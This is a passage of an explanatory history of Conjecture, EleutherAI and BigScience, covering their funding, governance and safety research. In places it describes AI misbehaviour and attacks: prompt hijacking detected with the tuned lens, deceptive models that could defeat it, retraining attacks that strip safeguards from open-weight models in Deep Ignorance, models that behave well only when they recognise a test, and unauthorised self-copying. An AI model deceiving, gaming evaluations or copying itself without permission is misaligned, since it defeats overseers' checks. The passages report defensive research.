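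Suppose a company wants an AI system to review a contract. A large language model might produce a good review in a single step, but nobody could say exactly how. A CoEm system would split the job into finding the clauses, comparing each with a standard form, listing the differences and judging their importance. Its developers could test each part separately. If the system later did something that none of the parts should be able to do, the developers would know something was wrong.

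Conjecture expected such a system to be worse than the best chatbots at some creative tasks but more reliable at following a fixed series of steps. Leahy did not present it as a solution to alignment. Buteau notes that Leahy distinguished a system that does what its user asks within known limits from one that would also refuse harmful requests, and that CoEm aimed only at the first. Leahy also warned that people could make a bounded system dangerous by removing its limits or running it in an open-ended loop.

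Conjecture kept most of the details private under the infohazard policy. Researchers who read the proposal asked for a concrete plan and the assumptions behind it, but by mid-2023 Conjecture had not answered them. Secrecy was defensible if the plan contained ideas that could make AI more capable, but it also prevented outsiders from judging whether the plan was promising. The critics suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers, which would have carried little risk for Conjecture.

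Money may have contributed to the change, since Conjecture announced it just as the attempt to raise funds from safety-minded donors was failing, and a system that reliably carries out business tasks is much easier to sell than interpretability research. But Leahy had other reasons to give up interpretability. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that the field faced serious barriers to making advanced AI safe and would by default probably do more harm than good. Understanding how a model works can help people improve it, and the improvements may arrive before the safety benefits do. Conjecture also thought its 2022 research had been weak, which was reason enough to try a different approach.

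The change led many of the company's researchers to leave. The two people behind janus had left in late 2022, and many of those who worked on interpretability, including Sharkey, followed after the turn to CoEm. The founders could now set the direction, which they never could with volunteers, but employees who disagreed could still resign, and their experience made it easy to find other jobs.

Much of the interpretability work continued elsewhere. Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) with four others. They used EleutherAI's Pythia models, and three of the five listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Conjecture had dropped this project, and it was now being continued at EleutherAI, which Conjecture's founders had left. In 2024 Gao and his colleagues at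 OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries on the activations of GPT-4. Black later joined the UK government's AI Security Institute and worked on *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether AI systems could copy themselves on to other computers without permission.

### The critics' case about profit, and Conjecture's reply

The anonymous critics published their essay on Conjecture while the company was making this change. They argued that its investors had, as far as they knew, little interest in alignment, and that Conjecture would have to show them a route to profit before it could raise more money. Even if it found a good product, they warned, a competitor could copy the product and improve it with a more powerful model from OpenAI or another large company. Conjecture would then have to train a comparable model, which would speed up the AI race, or pay one of those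 companies for access, which would help finance the race.

They thought this repeated EleutherAI's mistake. Leahy had built a large group and attracted commercial sponsors before it had produced much alignment research, and he now seemed to be doing the same with a company. They recommended that Conjecture stop hiring junior staff until it had a research direction that others in the field found promising. They also proposed that the founders keep their financial stake but transfer their votes to a board of outside advisers if the company grew beyond a certain size or if very powerful AI seemed imminent.

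Conjecture's leaders called the essay "a hit piece". They said it criticized plans they had already abandoned and relied on private conversations with funders, to which they could not properly respond. The critics answered that more than 90% of the essay came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, and pointed out that it had already said so in public.

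Conjecture also argued in its reply that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it, and that anyone who cared about slowing them down should campaign for a ban. This is a serious argument about the large companies, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company with excellent intentions can still run out of money. Conjecture declined to reply point by point unless the critics rewrote the essay, and said nothing about how it would sell products without being drawn into competition.

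Other alignment researchers argued over the essay when it appeared. One who had talked to current and former employees said that Conjecture had found investors who understood the mission, and that several were individuals whose convictions influenced their investments. Another thought it reasonable to assume that venture investors want profits unless there is good evidence otherwise. They may both have been right, since an investor can sincerely support a company's mission and still refuse to finance it for a third year without revenue.

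The researchers also disagreed about how to judge young laboratories. The critics thought that all of Conjecture's published work fell short of one workshop paper, the least demanding kind of publication at academic conferences. Conjecture's defender replied that the company had deliberately tried many ideas for about two weeks each, published what it found and moved on, a strategy that looks like failure until one of the ideas succeeds. The later popularity of SAEs supports the defender. It offers little support for Conjecture's business plan, because the people who had worked on the method were employed elsewhere by the time it became popular.

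### What founder control could not supply

Conjecture kept working on CoEm through 2024. In its plans for 2025, it described a broader programme of "cognitive software", which would apply established engineering practices, such as written specifications and separate tests for each part, to programs that contain AI. Its leaders hoped this might one day allow formal guarantees about what a system could do, but they did not claim to have any.

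Conjecture turned to a product during 2025, and in March 2026 Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective* that the company was closing. Buteau, who paraphrases the retrospective, attributes the 2025 change to a shortage of funds and to commercial competition. By then the large AI companies were selling models that could carry out long tasks on their own, so a small company had to persuade customers to accept a less capable system because it was more predictable. According to Buteau, Leahy also wrote that he had founded Conjecture partly because a volunteer group could not sustain safety research. Conjecture solved EleutherAI's shortage of paid time and sustained the research for longer than EleutherAI had by the time he founded it, but it ran short of revenue.

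The founders controlled the votes and board seats, so no investor could stop them from spending the first year on research with no obvious commercial use, keeping their models private, dropping one programme for another and finally closing the company. There is no public sign that Conjecture ever trained a model near the limit of what AI could do, which was what its critics had feared most. Its secrecy makes this hard to verify, but a company with such a model would have had strong reason to sell it in 2025.

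The founders' control over existing investors gave them no power over customers or over future investors, who could decline to invest. In the terms Pfeffer and Salancik used for organisations in general, Conjecture had limited what its suppliers of capital could demand, but it still needed the capital and had few other places to get it. A charity with the same staff would not have had to assign a third of them to transcription software. It would still have faced a similar funding problem, since the donors who turned Conjecture down might have turned down the charity too.

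The critics were right that money would become Conjecture's central difficulty, but wrong that it would push the company into the race. Its safety work shrank because the company had fewer people and more of them had to work on products. It is impossible to know whether the founders would have refused an offer of a hundred million dollars to train a very large model, and they never published a rule that would have bound them to refuse.

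Leahy then joined ControlAI, a non-profit he had already been advising, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. His profile on the group's website, *Connor Leahy*, lists him as US Executive Director. He has briefed the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore on the danger and now calls for an international ban on superintelligence, with monitoring to enforce it.

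## Did becoming a non-profit protect EleutherAI's safety research?

While Conjecture's founders tried to pay for alignment research as a company, the people who had stayed at EleutherAI turned their chat server into a charity. They announced the EleutherAI Institute in March 2023. It has no shareholders and still does safety research in late 2026. But EleutherAI had turned towards that research before it became a charity, because other groups were already publishing large models and Stella Biderman wanted to study how such models learn. Charity status helped to keep the work going by giving researchers an employer that no investor could buy. The work is small. The institute spent about $2.6 million in 2024, and only three of the thirteen people on its staff page belong to the team that studies interpretability and safety.

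### The turn began before the charity

People had drifted away from the server in mid-2022 because little research was happening there, so Biderman tried to restart it. From August she ran her Pythia project in a new public channel, and she persuaded two well-known members to run projects on the server too. Aran Komatsuzaki's project aimed to improve T5, an older Google language model, and Katherine Crowson's project was about image generators. Only Pythia had much to do with interpretability, so the revival began as an attempt to save the collective, with safety research as one part of it.

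Interpretability soon took up much of the group's energy. By EleutherAI's account, so many people joined the Pythia channel that interpretability needed its own section of the server. The group released the Pythia models on 16 December 2022, eleven weeks before it announced the institute. According to Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile drawn from official records, the US tax authority's ruling that made the institute a 501(c)(3) charity dates from November 2023. The legal form therefore can't have caused the shift to interpretability.

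The growing supply of open models explains part of the shift. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen from first place among freely available language models to a three-way tie for sixth, so researchers no longer needed EleutherAI to train large models for them. That was a good reason to stop, but it didn't make interpretability the obvious next step. Some members chose other subjects. The Polyglot team, for example, trained what EleutherAI called the best open Korean language model in the world.

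EleutherAI's choice of interpretability depended more on who was there, above all Biderman and Nora Belrose. Belrose wrote that too many people who care about alignment think open models are bad for the world, and that she disagreed "pretty strongly". Connor Leahy, who had come to distrust working in public, was by then at Conjecture. EleutherAI's safety research revived under people who saw openness as an advantage, and most of that work has been on making open models easier to study or harder to misuse.

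### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) let researchers study how training shapes a model, which the finished model alone does not show. The team trained sixteen models, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with one set of eight trained on the Pile and the other on the version without duplicate passages. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the models within each set were given the same passages in the same order.

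The researchers saved 154 versions of each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and one every thousand steps up to step 143,000. If a small model and a large one behave differently at step 60,000, the text can't be the reason, because both had been trained on the same passages. Earlier families of models didn't allow this kind of comparison. Some of Meta's OPT models came with only two saved versions, and some of the BLOOM models with eight.

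Biderman and colleagues ran three experiments to show how the models could be used. The first tested whether a model is more likely to memorize a passage that appears late in training. If so, developers could protect private text by putting it near the beginning. The researchers found that position made no difference. Memorized passages occurred throughout training like random events with a steady average rate, so moving private text would not help protect it.

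Other researchers had found that models answer factual questions better when the terms in the question are common in the training data, but they had looked mainly at finished models. Pythia's second experiment tracked when this pattern begins during training. It was absent until about step 65,000, 45% of the way through, and then appeared in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. The smaller models largely never showed it.

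For the third, the researchers went back to saved versions of the models and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored as less biased on a test of gender stereotypes. Because the researchers had changed nothing else, they could attribute the improvement to the pronouns. Studies of finished models can usually show only that biased text and biased models are correlated.

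The three concern privacy, factual recall and prejudice. None deals directly with the danger that had worried EleutherAI's founders, a capable system with the wrong goal. Pythia matters to alignment mostly as a tool for other people, including those who applied sparse autoencoders to it after leaving Conjecture. It attracted far more interest than the partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B had. Within a week of its release, two papers had cited Pythia and a dozen people had written to EleutherAI about it.

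Pythia's design also suggests that attracting users or publicity was not the group's main goal. Biderman and colleagues kept the models as alike as possible instead of tuning each one to perform well, and accepted choices that they expected to make the smaller models worse. Pythia still did about as well as OPT models of the same size.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is closer to the original concern, because it is a way of seeing what a model is about to answer before it has finished computing. A language model works in layers. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers, h, and after the last layer a fixed table of weights, W, converts the list into a score for every possible next token. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, applies that last step early, to the list from a layer in the middle:

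p = softmax(Wh)

This often fails, because the middle layers needn't arrange their numbers in the way that W expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example with EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens produced nothing sensible before layer 21. On BLOOM it was unreliable too. The tuned lens adds a small translator for each layer, made up of a table of numbers A and a list b:

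p = softmax(W(Ah + b))

(Both formulas leave out a step that rescales the numbers.) The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained only A and b, to bring the prediction read from each layer as close as possible to the model's final one. These predictions had much lower perplexity than the logit lens's, and people could follow them from early layers onwards.

A translator trained this way might learn to guess the answer itself. To check, the researchers identified the features of the hidden numbers that most influenced the lens, and found that these also strongly influenced the model. Prompts written to hijack a model tend to produce an unusual sequence of predictions from layer to layer, which the researchers were able to use to detect them.

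The tuned lens may be of limited use against a deceptive system, because it learns to match the model's final output. If a model represented the truth internally but reliably output something false, the translator for each layer might learn to produce the falsehood too. Shivanshu Purohit, one of the institute's first leaders, told The NonProfit Times that he was most excited about drawing out a model's hidden knowledge because it would still help when models were able to "trick/lie to humans". The tuned lens is a useful step towards that, but it doesn't solve the problem.

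EleutherAI's members had begun both Pythia and the tuned lens as volunteers or with Stability AI's help. The two projects show what research the group wanted to do by the end of 2022. To continue it, the group needed a better arrangement than having members work in their spare time and on another company's payroll.

### An institute with a board

EleutherAI said it founded the institute because most contributors could not keep up advanced research on top of a forty-hour week at another job. Even Biderman was still working at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton when she announced the institute. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that a non-profit would be "more on brand" than a company and that it had allowed the group to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. Neither Biderman nor Purohit said they had chosen non-profit status to protect safety research from funders, so any protection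 it gave was largely a side effect.

The institute did give someone formal responsibility for alignment, which the volunteer collective had never done. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, Curtis Huebner became head of alignment, while Biderman became executive director and head of research and Purohit became head of engineering. The alignment post doesn't seem to have lasted. As of December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* lists no head of alignment, and Biderman is the only one of the three still on it.

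Sources differ on who sat on the board. EleutherAI listed Leahy and Colin Raffel as directors, and the anonymous critics also listed Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The NonProfit Times instead reported that Leahy was on a "board of advisers", which normally has no decision-making power.

The institute's 2024 tax return, republished on Siviq, a website that collects American charities' returns, lists Mostaque and Raffel as unpaid board members who each gave about an hour a week. Leahy isn't listed. The board had three voting members at the end of the year, and the third was almost certainly Biderman, the only officer on the return. Since the return names no other directors, Mostaque must still have been on the board in December 2024, nine months after he resigned from Stability.

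The return doesn't prove that Mostaque was already a director in 2023, but it makes the critics' account easy to believe. Leahy may have joined the board and left, or he may never have taken up the seat. Either way, by 2024 nobody on the board was known mainly for alignment research.

On paper, the two outside directors could outvote Biderman, and one of them had founded the company that did most to revive the group in 2022. To handle such conflicts, the institute has directors fill in a questionnaire about their interests every year, and a director with a conflict may not vote. But Biderman keeps the questionnaires herself, and excluding one of the three directors leaves only two votes. The institute lets strangers listen in on its research meetings, but it doesn't publish its conflict-of-interest policy, its governing documents or its financial statements, and no outside accountant audited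 its 2024 accounts.

No public evidence suggests that Mostaque used his seat to influence the research. The institute's best-known safety study from the following year, described below, had no obvious value to Stability.

### Could the donors influence the research?

Reporters immediately asked whether donors would shape the institute's research. LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023), a TechCrunch article republished by a Lebanese broadcaster, pointed out that Stability and Hugging Face had both raised a lot of venture capital and might influence what the institute studied. It cited research that had found a link between donations and whether non-profits comment on proposed government rules. That finding is more relevant to EleutherAI's policy work than to its choice of experiments, but it was reasonable to suspect donor influence. Most of the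 other first donors (CoreWeave, Lambda, Canva and Nat Friedman) also had a commercial interest in AI.

Biderman answered that EleutherAI did not develop models "at the behest of commercial entities". She thought having several sponsors made the institute more independent, and that it would be much more worrying if a single technology company paid for everything. Pfeffer and Salancik's resource dependence theory supports her view.

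The tax return gives a way to test how varied the support really was. New charities have to report how much of their income counts as support from the public. A gift from one donor counts only up to 2% of the charity's total support, although the rule exempts governments and some other charities. EleutherAI received $4,768,709 in 2023 and 2024 together, so the limit was:

0.02 × $4,768,709 = $95,374

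Of the total, $4,173,893 was above the limit, which left only $594,769 that counted as public support. Every donor who exceeded the limit contributed $95,374 to that smaller figure, and it has room for six such contributions at most:

$594,769 ÷ $95,374 ≈ 6.2

So no more than six donors gave at least 89% of the institute's money in its first two years. The public version of the return leaves out their names. EleutherAI had several sponsors, as Biderman said, but losing any large one would have hurt its finances. It will also need to look for more donors because of tax law. After its first five years, a charity of this kind normally has to get a third of its support from the public by this measure, though some can qualify with a tenth. EleutherAI's share was about 12%.

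EleutherAI's mix of donors has become less commercial. Hugging Face and Stability were still donating in early 2025, but by then the donors also included the Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on AI risks since 2015. At least one large foundation therefore had its own reasons to want safety research from EleutherAI.

The institute also receives support other than money. It spent about $69,000 on information technology in 2024, far too little to train large models. Charities leave donated services out of their income on this form, so donated computing time probably doesn't appear in its accounts. At Amazon's list price, training the Pythia models alone would have cost more than 40% of what the institute spent in 2024.

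Some of the processors have come from the US government, which had nothing to sell. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told US senators that EleutherAI, LAION and the Canadian institute Mila shared a grant of computing time on the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In return, EleutherAI taught the laboratory's staff to train language models, much as it had once taught CoreWeave. EleutherAI still depends on donated hardware for large training runs, as its volunteers did in 2021.

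### The refused $100 million

The clearest test of the institute's independence was a funding offer. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), a prominent Silicon Valley venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its 501(c)(3) status. Biderman declined. The Chronicle put the sum at more than thirty times EleutherAI's annual budget, which is consistent with the institute's tax returns.

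| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $1,960,567 | $2,808,142 |
| Spending | $1,348,902 | $2,574,843 |
| Spending on pay and benefits | $1,177,645 | $1,950,666 |
| Surplus | $611,665 | $233,299 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $611,665 | $844,964 |

At its 2024 rate of spending, the institute had enough in reserve to last about four months, while $100 million would have lasted 39 years.

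The story has weaknesses as evidence. The Chronicle didn't name the investor or give a date, and Biderman, who benefits from telling it, seems to be the source. The offer was also a promise to raise money, which is worth less than money already raised. But the offer is plausible, because investors were putting far larger sums into AI companies at the time. EleutherAI has also stayed a charity and kept its spending low, which fits the account.

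The offer shows how charity status could help protect EleutherAI's purpose. An investor who wants a return has to own something, and nobody can own part of a charity. The investor therefore could not buy in and press for changes later, but had to ask for the change first, as a single decision that Biderman and the board could refuse. A charity's leaders at least know when an investor is asking them to give up its purpose, whereas a company can lose its purpose through many small compromises with its investors.

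Becoming a non-profit did not guarantee that EleutherAI would never seek investors. OpenAI also began as a non-profit, in 2015, and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, because training its models had come to cost more than donations could cover. Foundations now ask Biderman how they can know that EleutherAI won't do the same.

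The best answer is that EleutherAI has much less use for $100 million than it once did. Biderman told the Chronicle that it no longer tries to build the largest open models "because there are other people doing it". Matching the best models of 2024 would have taken more money than donors could give, and refusing $100 million would have meant abandoning the plan. Studying models of a few billion parameters took far less. By publishing their weights, other groups thus also made EleutherAI's plans cheap enough for a charity to fund.

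The refusal left EleutherAI paying much less than the large AI companies. In 2024 Biderman earned $200,000, Belrose about $165,000, and the next four highest-paid people between $104,000 and $125,000. These are good salaries for a charity, but Biderman said that staff who were hired away by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay. A researcher on $110,000 could therefore expect $330,000 to $440,000 at one of those companies. Two of the six were no longer listed on the staff page by December 2026. Salaries had let people do safety research as their job, but they could still be tempted away by better-paid work, as the volunteers had been when their group broke up in 2022.

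It is also unclear how much of the refusal was about safety. Biderman said that the public needs experts who understand AI, do research on it, promote access to it and have no financial stake in its success. Such experts benefit safety research, but they benefit every other kind of independent research too. She was mainly defending independence, which also protected the safety work.

### Deep Ignorance

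The institute's most important safety study addresses an old objection to EleutherAI's releases, that anyone can strip the safeguards from a model with open weights. Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or put filters around it. Biderman had told the Senate that the filters on popular commercial models were "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe". *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the study, argues that these safeguards can work only when people use a model through its developer's service.

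In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of models instead. Three of the ten authors worked at EleutherAI, and the other seven at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers reasoned that a model never trained on text about a dangerous subject has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. To test this, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the same design as a Pythia model. They trained one on the full data and the others on versions from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

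Examining hundreds of millions of documents closely would have taken too much computation, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. A simple program searched for specialist terms and passed every document with few or none, which was more than 90% of them. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then classified the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase.

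The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, not on real instructions for causing harm. They assumed that a model lacking the harmless information would also lack the harmful information. The filtered models did badly on these questions and about as well as the unfiltered one on everything else the researchers measured.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by retraining them on the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model's main training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of this. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best of the other methods compared. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on. The result shows that filtering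 makes an attack slower and more expensive, but not that it makes one impossible.

The study has other limits, several of which the authors stated prominently:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes what the model remembers and leaves its ability to read.
- A second kind of safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But no defence that they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.
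- The models were small and weaker than others of their size. The researchers stopped adding training data once the unfiltered one could answer half the test questions, when guessing would get a quarter right.
- They also tried training models on documents that they had generated for the purpose, and reported that this had not worked well at scale.

A stronger model might work out the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, and the study can't show how likely that is. Filtering also protects against people who misuse AI but doesn't address a model's goals, so *Deep Ignorance* is safety research but not alignment research.

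Within those limits, the study is a good example of what the institute was for. A company that publishes weights has little reason to pay to find out how easily people can undo its safeguards, and a university laboratory would struggle to train several models from scratch. EleutherAI could do it because its staff knew how to train models, and it published the models, code and data so that others could check the work. The group could also answer its critics better than in 2021, when it could only argue that its models were too weak to matter.

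O'Brien, who led EleutherAI's side of the study, has moved on and is now building Geodesic Research, a new laboratory for safety research that needs a lot of computing power. As with Leo Gao and the Conjecture researchers, the work will probably continue elsewhere, and EleutherAI has to find someone new to start the next project.

### EleutherAI in 2026

EleutherAI now divides its research into nine areas, three of which it calls safety. One covers safeguards for models with open weights, the subject of *Deep Ignorance*. Another covers privacy and security, including memorization, which Pythia's first experiment examined. The third, behavioural safety, is closest to what the founders had in mind. EleutherAI says its researchers there study deception, flattery and "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a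 test would defeat most of the checks developers rely on.

The staff are less evenly divided than the areas. Belrose leads an interpretability team of three, which is also responsible for open-weight and behavioural safety. Seven people work on data, evaluation, software and languages other than English. The remaining three are Biderman, an assistant and Aviya Skowron, who heads policy and ethics. This headcount understates the safety work a little, because safety researchers also use the larger team's evaluation software and open data. But the software and data are just as useful to companies that want to build better models, so counting them as safety work would be generous.

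The number of people paid to do research at EleutherAI has probably fallen since March 2023, but it is hard to tell by how much. At least 20 people worked full-time then, and EleutherAI didn't say who was paying them. The institute's tax return for 2024 lists 15 employees and seven people working abroad, and the two groups may overlap. EleutherAI now counts 15 full- and part-time staff, although its staff page names 13. If some of the original 20 were never on the institute's payroll, the decline is smaller than a comparison of 20 with 15 suggests.

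EleutherAI still has volunteers. The Chronicle wrote in 2025 that it had hundreds, while EleutherAI itself counts about a dozen who take part regularly. The counts differ because people define "volunteer" differently, as they did at BigScience. A server with thousands of visitors can have a few hundred who help once and a dozen who help regularly.

In August 2025 EleutherAI tried to turn more of the visitors into researchers through the Summer of Open AI Research, which began with a conversation in the server's off-topic channel and had no budget. EleutherAI wrote the following May that the organizers had expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. They accepted 142 people for twelve projects led by researchers from EleutherAI and elsewhere. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 people were still active at the end. EleutherAI ran a second programme in 2026.

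Seventy per cent is a high retention rate for an unpaid online programme, but the programme did less for safety than for research in general. The first summer produced at least four workshop papers, one each on continuing piano music, compressing audio, how badly models that interpret pictures understand space, and reducing false statements by language models. Only the last is plainly related to safety. One participant went on to a fellowship at MATS, the alignment training programme that Conjecture had hosted in London. EleutherAI still attracts people who want to do AI research and introduces some of them to safety, much as it did in 2021.

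A newer programme, the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, is aimed directly at safety. EleutherAI runs it with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. The name suggests that it supports work like *Deep Ignorance*, in which developers build protection into a model from the start. EleutherAI's website lists the programme but gives no budget, participants or results, so for now it is evidence of little more than intent.

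Charity status has protected EleutherAI from some dangers. Its staff could have lost their jobs in Stability's crisis if they had stayed on that company's payroll. If Biderman had taken the $100 million, investors would have expected a product, and Conjecture's experience suggests that the researchers would have had to build it. The institute has also paid its researchers and published everything it wanted to, which neither the volunteers nor Conjecture managed for as long.

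The law does not specifically protect safety research. The institute's tax return lists its purpose as research on interpretability and alignment, access to models and public education. A charity's directors can usually reword such a statement, and EleutherAI could work only on mathematics and protein structures and still be a lawful charity. Safety research has lasted because Biderman and Belrose wanted to do it, stayed when they could have earned much more elsewhere, and found donors to fund it. If the three people on the interpretability team left together, as many of the alignment researchers did in 2022, the institute's legal form would not oblige it to replace them.

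## How did BigScience and LAION handle safety without an alignment programme?

At EleutherAI, safety research depended on a few people who wanted to do it. BigScience and LAION never had an alignment programme, and their safety work dealt with harm that models and data sets could already cause. BigScience's members wrote an ethical charter, collected much of their training text source by source and put conditions on the use of their model, BLOOM. But the project had formally ended by the time they released BLOOM, and nobody had the job of enforcing the conditions. LAION used software to choose billions of images, and its filters missed links to pictures of child sexual abuse. It took the data set offline when outsiders found the links, and released a cleaned version eight months later.

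### A project built around a supercomputer

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the agency that provides France's national supercomputers, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the centre that runs the Jean Zay supercomputer. Jean Zay had close to 2,700 GPUs, and the three soon decided to train a language model with around 100 billion parameters. According to Akiki and colleagues, they were troubled that companies trained such models privately, without oversight from other researchers or from the people most likely to be hurt. In their request for computer time, they named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values.

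BigScience began with ten groups and grew to thirty, covering subjects such as model design, data, evaluation, law and ethics. The groups' chairs held a joint call every two weeks. BigScience made decisions by consensus, which meant addressing the concerns of everyone who was affected or had relevant expertise before moving on. At EleutherAI, a member with an idea could start work without asking anyone. BigScience's method was slower, but it gave people with ethical or legal objections a regular place to raise them.

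### How members wrote the charter

A group of members drafted the ethical charter in live meetings every two weeks, with written comments in between. They struggled to involve others until there was a first draft to argue about. They adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached participants who had no time for ethical debates but left little room to object to individual points.

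The drafters called their approach value pluralism. People could rank the project's values differently, but nobody could dismiss any of them as unimportant. They also distinguished lasting values from those that were only a means to them. Inclusivity, for example, was a lasting value, while working across disciplines was a way to achieve it and could be replaced by something better.

BigScience's charter did not rank its values, which probably made it easier for hundreds of people from 38 countries to agree on it. But two of those values, openness and responsibility, conflict when a group has to choose whether to publish a model that somebody could misuse. BigScience's members couldn't use the charter to settle that question, so they had to work out an answer later, in the licence.

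### What the charter changed in the training text

The charter's influence is clearest in ROOTS, the 1.6 terabytes of text that BigScience used to train BLOOM. ROOTS combines 498 smaller data sets in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. According to *BLOOM*, members asked permission to use particular sources where they could, including articles from the newspaper *Le Monde*. They kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so they could trace each text and handle it according to its own terms. Any three participants fluent in a language could add it to the project if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing.

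Members also considered how filters affect the people whose writing they remove. In an earlier project by other researchers, a list of banned words meant to remove pornography had also removed text by gay and transgender people and text in African American English. BigScience therefore designed its filters to catch spam and garbled pages, not offensive subjects, and fluent speakers set the thresholds for each language. Members left judgements about content to the people who picked the sources.

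BigScience's members could not select enough text by hand to train BLOOM, so about 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a collection of text from a general crawl of the web. They considered OSCAR the greatest risk to privacy and used software to delete personal details, such as social security numbers, from it.

BigScience published 223 of the 498 sources in ROOTS. It withheld the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the people who had supplied them, and invited applications from researchers who needed the full text. This was a sacrifice for a project that had put openness first among its values, and BigScience made it before any scandal. EleutherAI had left some sources out of the Pile for similar reasons, but BigScience restricted more than half of its sources.

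The most ambitious part of the plan was an international network in which the owners of texts would make formal agreements with the institutions that stored them, so that the owners kept a say in how others used their work. Members designed the network but had too little time to set it up fully before training had to start.

### The licence and who could enforce it

BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but restricted how they could use it. It released the model under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), a type of licence that lets people copy and modify a model but adds rules on how they use it. BLOOM's licence has 13 such rules. Users may not, for example, offer medical advice with the model, use it to predict whether someone will commit a crime, or publish its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B with no comparable limits.

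The drafters tried to close the obvious loopholes by defining a "derived work" broadly enough to include retrained versions of BLOOM and smaller models distilled from its outputs. The training code has a separate licence that allows any use, since the same code can train harmless or harmful models.

Enforcement is much harder. BigScience could not detect a violation by someone running BLOOM on a private machine. It never became a legal entity, so it could not sue a violator itself, and it is unclear which of its hundreds of contributors or their employers could. A court would also have to decide whether copyright protects the model. Copyright normally covers things that people create, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers numbers that a computer set during training. If it doesn't, the licence's rules may bind only people who agreed to them, and not those who got a copy elsewhere. No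 court appears to have tested BLOOM's licence.

The rules can still have some effect. A hospital or large company has lawyers who read licences, and it will usually avoid a clear breach even if the risk of a lawsuit is low. The licence therefore works best on careless but respectable users. It does little about the deliberate misuse that people usually fear from open weights, because a fraudster will ignore it.

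### Public computing time and a fixed end

Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours. At Amazon's list price, that would have cost roughly $4.4 million, about six times as much as the training run for GPT-NeoX-20B. GENCI supplied more computing time for a single model than any other sponsor in this history. It had nothing to sell, and BigScience didn't have to give it a week's head start, a distilled model or a customer in return. Members could spend time on work with no commercial use, such as estimating BLOOM's carbon emissions. They estimated that the electricity for the training run produced 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 502 tonnes for GPT-3. BLOOM's figure was lower mainly because France gets most of its power from nuclear plants.

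Public money changed the form of the pressure but did not remove it. The booking on Jean Zay set the deadline that rushed the work on data governance. BigScience also had no money for wages or for expenses such as text licences. When consensus came too slowly to meet a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own staff. Two of its employees, one full-time and one part-time, managed the programme, and most discussions took place on the company's Slack workspace. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without this help.

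Hugging Face therefore had more influence than the word "volunteer" suggests. It also benefited from BLOOM, since it hosts open models and BLOOM was one of the largest. There is no sign that it used its position to weaken the charter or the licence, and as a host of other people's models it had its own reasons to want clear rules on their use. But several of those who reported on the project worked there, and they were less likely than outsiders to notice if the company's interests had shaped what seemed reasonable.

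The project's planned end also protected it. BigScience held its last workshop on 27 May 2022 and released BLOOM about six weeks later. With no payroll to maintain and no second model to fund, it had no reason to compromise its values to please the next sponsor. It had no organisation left to protect, unlike Michels's party officials, who protected theirs at the expense of its purpose. But the planned end also left nobody responsible for the model. A company could assign staff to fix a dangerous flaw in its product, but BigScience's members had gone back to their jobs.

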